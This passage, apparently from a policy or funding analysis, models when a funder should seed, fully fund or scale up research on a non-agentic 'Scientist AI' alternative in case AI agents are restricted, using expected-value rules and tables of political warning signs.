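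If new money instead halves the time, the early team needs one more year and the late team needs two. They get 9 and 8 usable years, so the gap shrinks to one year and v has to exceed 4C. This is the model's most useful result for someone who favours deferral, because it only assumes that money speeds up the research, not that the early research fails or that the restriction is unlikely.

Both changes could happen together. By the earlier guesses, ample money would cut the lead time by a third and losing agents would add about 35%. The combined effect would be to multiply the lead time by 0.67 × 1.35, or about 0.9, so the two changes would nearly cancel out and the gap in the first case would be 1.8 years instead of two. The guesses are too unreliable to show which effect would be larger.

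A law that delayed large training runs would change the result more, because a team that had reached only small models would lose most of its head start. Starting early would save almost no time if such a law came in two years, but it would save the full length of the wait if the law came in four years and the team had already released its system.

### A prize for being ready early

Some benefits go only to an alternative that is ready soon after the restriction begins, when officials may be deciding which systems to exempt and businesses may be choosing replacements for their agents. Suppose being ready within one year of the restriction brings a benefit worth B.

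If the lead time is L years and the restriction is T years away, a team that starts now will finish L − T years after the restriction begins. With a lead time of four years, it wins the prize only if the restriction is at least three years away. A team that waits for the restriction can win only if emergency money cuts its lead time to one year. If that money halved the time the remaining work takes, a team that started now could win even if the restriction came in two years. Without the money, if losing agents made the remaining work take 1.5 times as long, the restriction would have to be at least three years and four months away for the early team to win.

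When the early team can win, the rule becomes

p × (v × extra usable years + B) > (1 − p) × (C − g)

If a restriction comes in three years and lasts ten, an early start gives three extra years. Without a prize, starting early is worthwhile if v is more than about 1.3C. A prize worth 2C lowers that threshold to about 0.7C. The same prize has no effect on the decision if the restriction is two years away and nothing speeds up the work, because neither team can win it.

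The risk of missing a chance to shape new rules is therefore a reason to start now only if the restriction is neither very close nor so far off that the funder can safely begin next year. However, results from small models might be enough to get non-agentic AI considered in the debate, and they would be available much sooner than a finished system.

### Seeding

Suppose the four-year programme costs C in total. Seeding, the slow early part, takes the first two years and costs 0.2C. The remaining two years cost 0.8C.

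If a ten-year restriction comes in two years, a seeded programme is exactly as far along as one that started in full. Both finish two years later and give 8 usable years. But if no restriction comes, the seeding funder has lost only 0.2C. Compared with waiting, seeding pays if

0.2 × v × 2 > 0.8 × 0.2C

or v > 0.4C, a fifth of what a full start requires. (A full start here means committing all of C at the outset, for example by signing long contracts for chips and staff. A funder who could cancel everything after two years would really be seeding.)

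Seeding does less well if the restriction comes later, because the seeded programme stops after two years while the full one continues.

| Restriction comes in | Usable years, full start | Usable years, seeding | Usable years, waiting | Who wins the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 | 7 | 6 | Nobody |
| 2 years | 8 | 8 | 6 | Nobody |
| 3 years | 9 | 8 | 6 | Full start |
| 4 years | 10 | 8 | 6 | Full start |

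Funders don't know which of these rows they are in. If the four dates are equally likely, a full start gives an average of 8.5 usable years, seeding 7.75 and waiting 6. With a 20% chance of a restriction, and ignoring the prize and any value without a restriction, the best choice depends on v:

- wait if v is less than about 0.46C
- seed if v is between about 0.46C and 4.3C
- start in full if v is more than about 4.3C

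Seeding is the best choice over a wide range because it supplies 70% of the extra years for 20% of the money at risk. A prize worth 4C would lower the upper limit of that range to 1.6C. A finished system worth C/2 without a restriction would do the same if the seeded work alone were worth nothing. A funder who expects guardrails to be valuable therefore has much more reason to finish the system than one who considers only restrictions.

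Emergency money would make seeding better still. A seeded programme still needs two years of work when the restriction begins. If the money halved that time, the system would be ready one year into the restriction and the programme would win the prize. Without the money, a one-year restriction would end before the system was ready, and seeding would fail completely.

The calculation also assumes that the design works. Suppose it has only a 30% chance of working, and the first two years show whether it does. If the restriction comes in two years, seeding beats waiting only if v exceeds about 1.3C. A full start beats waiting only if v exceeds about 2.9C, even if the full programme can stop when the design fails. Doubt about the design therefore raises the v needed to justify any early work, but seeding still requires a lower v than a full start.

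The result depends most on the assumption that early work is cheap and later work is expensive. If the first two years cost half of C instead of a fifth, and the restriction is two years away, seeding would beat waiting only if v exceeded C. Early research on Scientist AI has been cheap compared with training a leading model, but nobody knows how much it will cost to get convincing results.

### If readiness makes a restriction more likely

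The model treats p as fixed, but a ready substitute may raise it. Let p₀ be the probability if the funder waits and p₁ the probability if the funder starts now. Let N be how much better off people are with a restriction than without one, given that the funder started early. Leaving out the prize, starting now pays if

p₀ × v × (extra usable years) + (p₁ − p₀) × N > (1 − p₀) × (C − g)

In the first case, suppose that an early start raises the probability from 20% to 30% and that N is 4C. The new term is then 0.4C, so v has to exceed C instead of 2C. If the funder thinks a restriction would do harm and sets N at −4C, v has to exceed 3C. Two funders who agree about the research could therefore disagree about when to start it because they disagree about restricting agents.

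The effect on seeding is proportionally larger. If small-model results alone raised the probability by 10 percentage points and N was 4C, the gain of 0.4C would exceed the 0.16C of expected waste, even if the alternative was never useful for anything else. A rise of 4 points would break even. But the results have to be public before politicians decide, and even 4 points is a lot to expect from a few experiments.

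If p stays low because no alternative exists, a funder who waits until p is high enough may never begin. A plan to wait should therefore set a date to review the decision, even if nothing has happened by then.

### When to scale up

After seeding, the funder has to decide when to pay for the expensive part. Suppose that an event suggests a restriction will come in n years, with probability p. Scaling up at that point costs 0.8C and brings the system forward by n years, up to the two years that the work takes. It wins the prize if n is at least 1. The probability at which scaling up breaks even is

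0.8C ÷ (0.8C + n × v + B)

where B counts only if there is time to win it. If v and B are both equal to C, and the system is worth nothing without a restriction, the results are:

| Warning before the restriction | Scale up if its probability is above |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% |
| 1 year | 29% |
| 2 years | 21% |

A weak signal two years ahead is therefore a better reason to scale up than a fairly strong one six months ahead. Funders who wait until they are sure before spending the larger sum may lose much of the benefit. At the 29% threshold, about seven in ten alarms would be false, but a false alarm costs less than it seems to, because the funder would still own a large system that could be updated for a later restriction. An unseeded programme would need three years' warning to get the same benefit.

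The next table turns this into events a funder could watch for. The responses assume that someone has already paid for the seeding. Canada's and Germany's funding for LawZero may cover most of it.

| Event | What it changes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Small models become more honest without losing capability | The design is more likely to work, and less work remains | Pay for a medium-sized model, and reserve staff and chips for a large one |
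| Small models fail, and a second attempt also fails | The design is less likely to work | Stop, and test a different design |
| Companies sign contracts to pay for guardrails | g rises | Scale up without waiting for a restriction if g approaches the remaining cost |
| A leading candidate for president in 2028 promises binding limits on agents | p rises, with a year or more of warning | Scale up if the probability passes the threshold for that much warning |
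| One chamber of Congress passes limits on agents that leave predictors legal, and the president doesn't threaten a veto | p rises sharply, with perhaps a year or less of warning | Scale up at once |
| A bill to cap all large training runs gets equally far | Work that isn't finished before the law loses most of its value | Scale up only if the system can be released in time; otherwise seek an exemption |
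| A company pauses its agents for a few weeks | Very little, because D is too short | Keep to the existing plan |

The table leaves out AI incidents because incidents alone seldom lead to binding rules. After an incident, the funder should estimate p again and perhaps offer legislators the results so far. The funder should also read the bills themselves rather than rely on headlines, since a limit on agents and a cap on training require nearly opposite responses.
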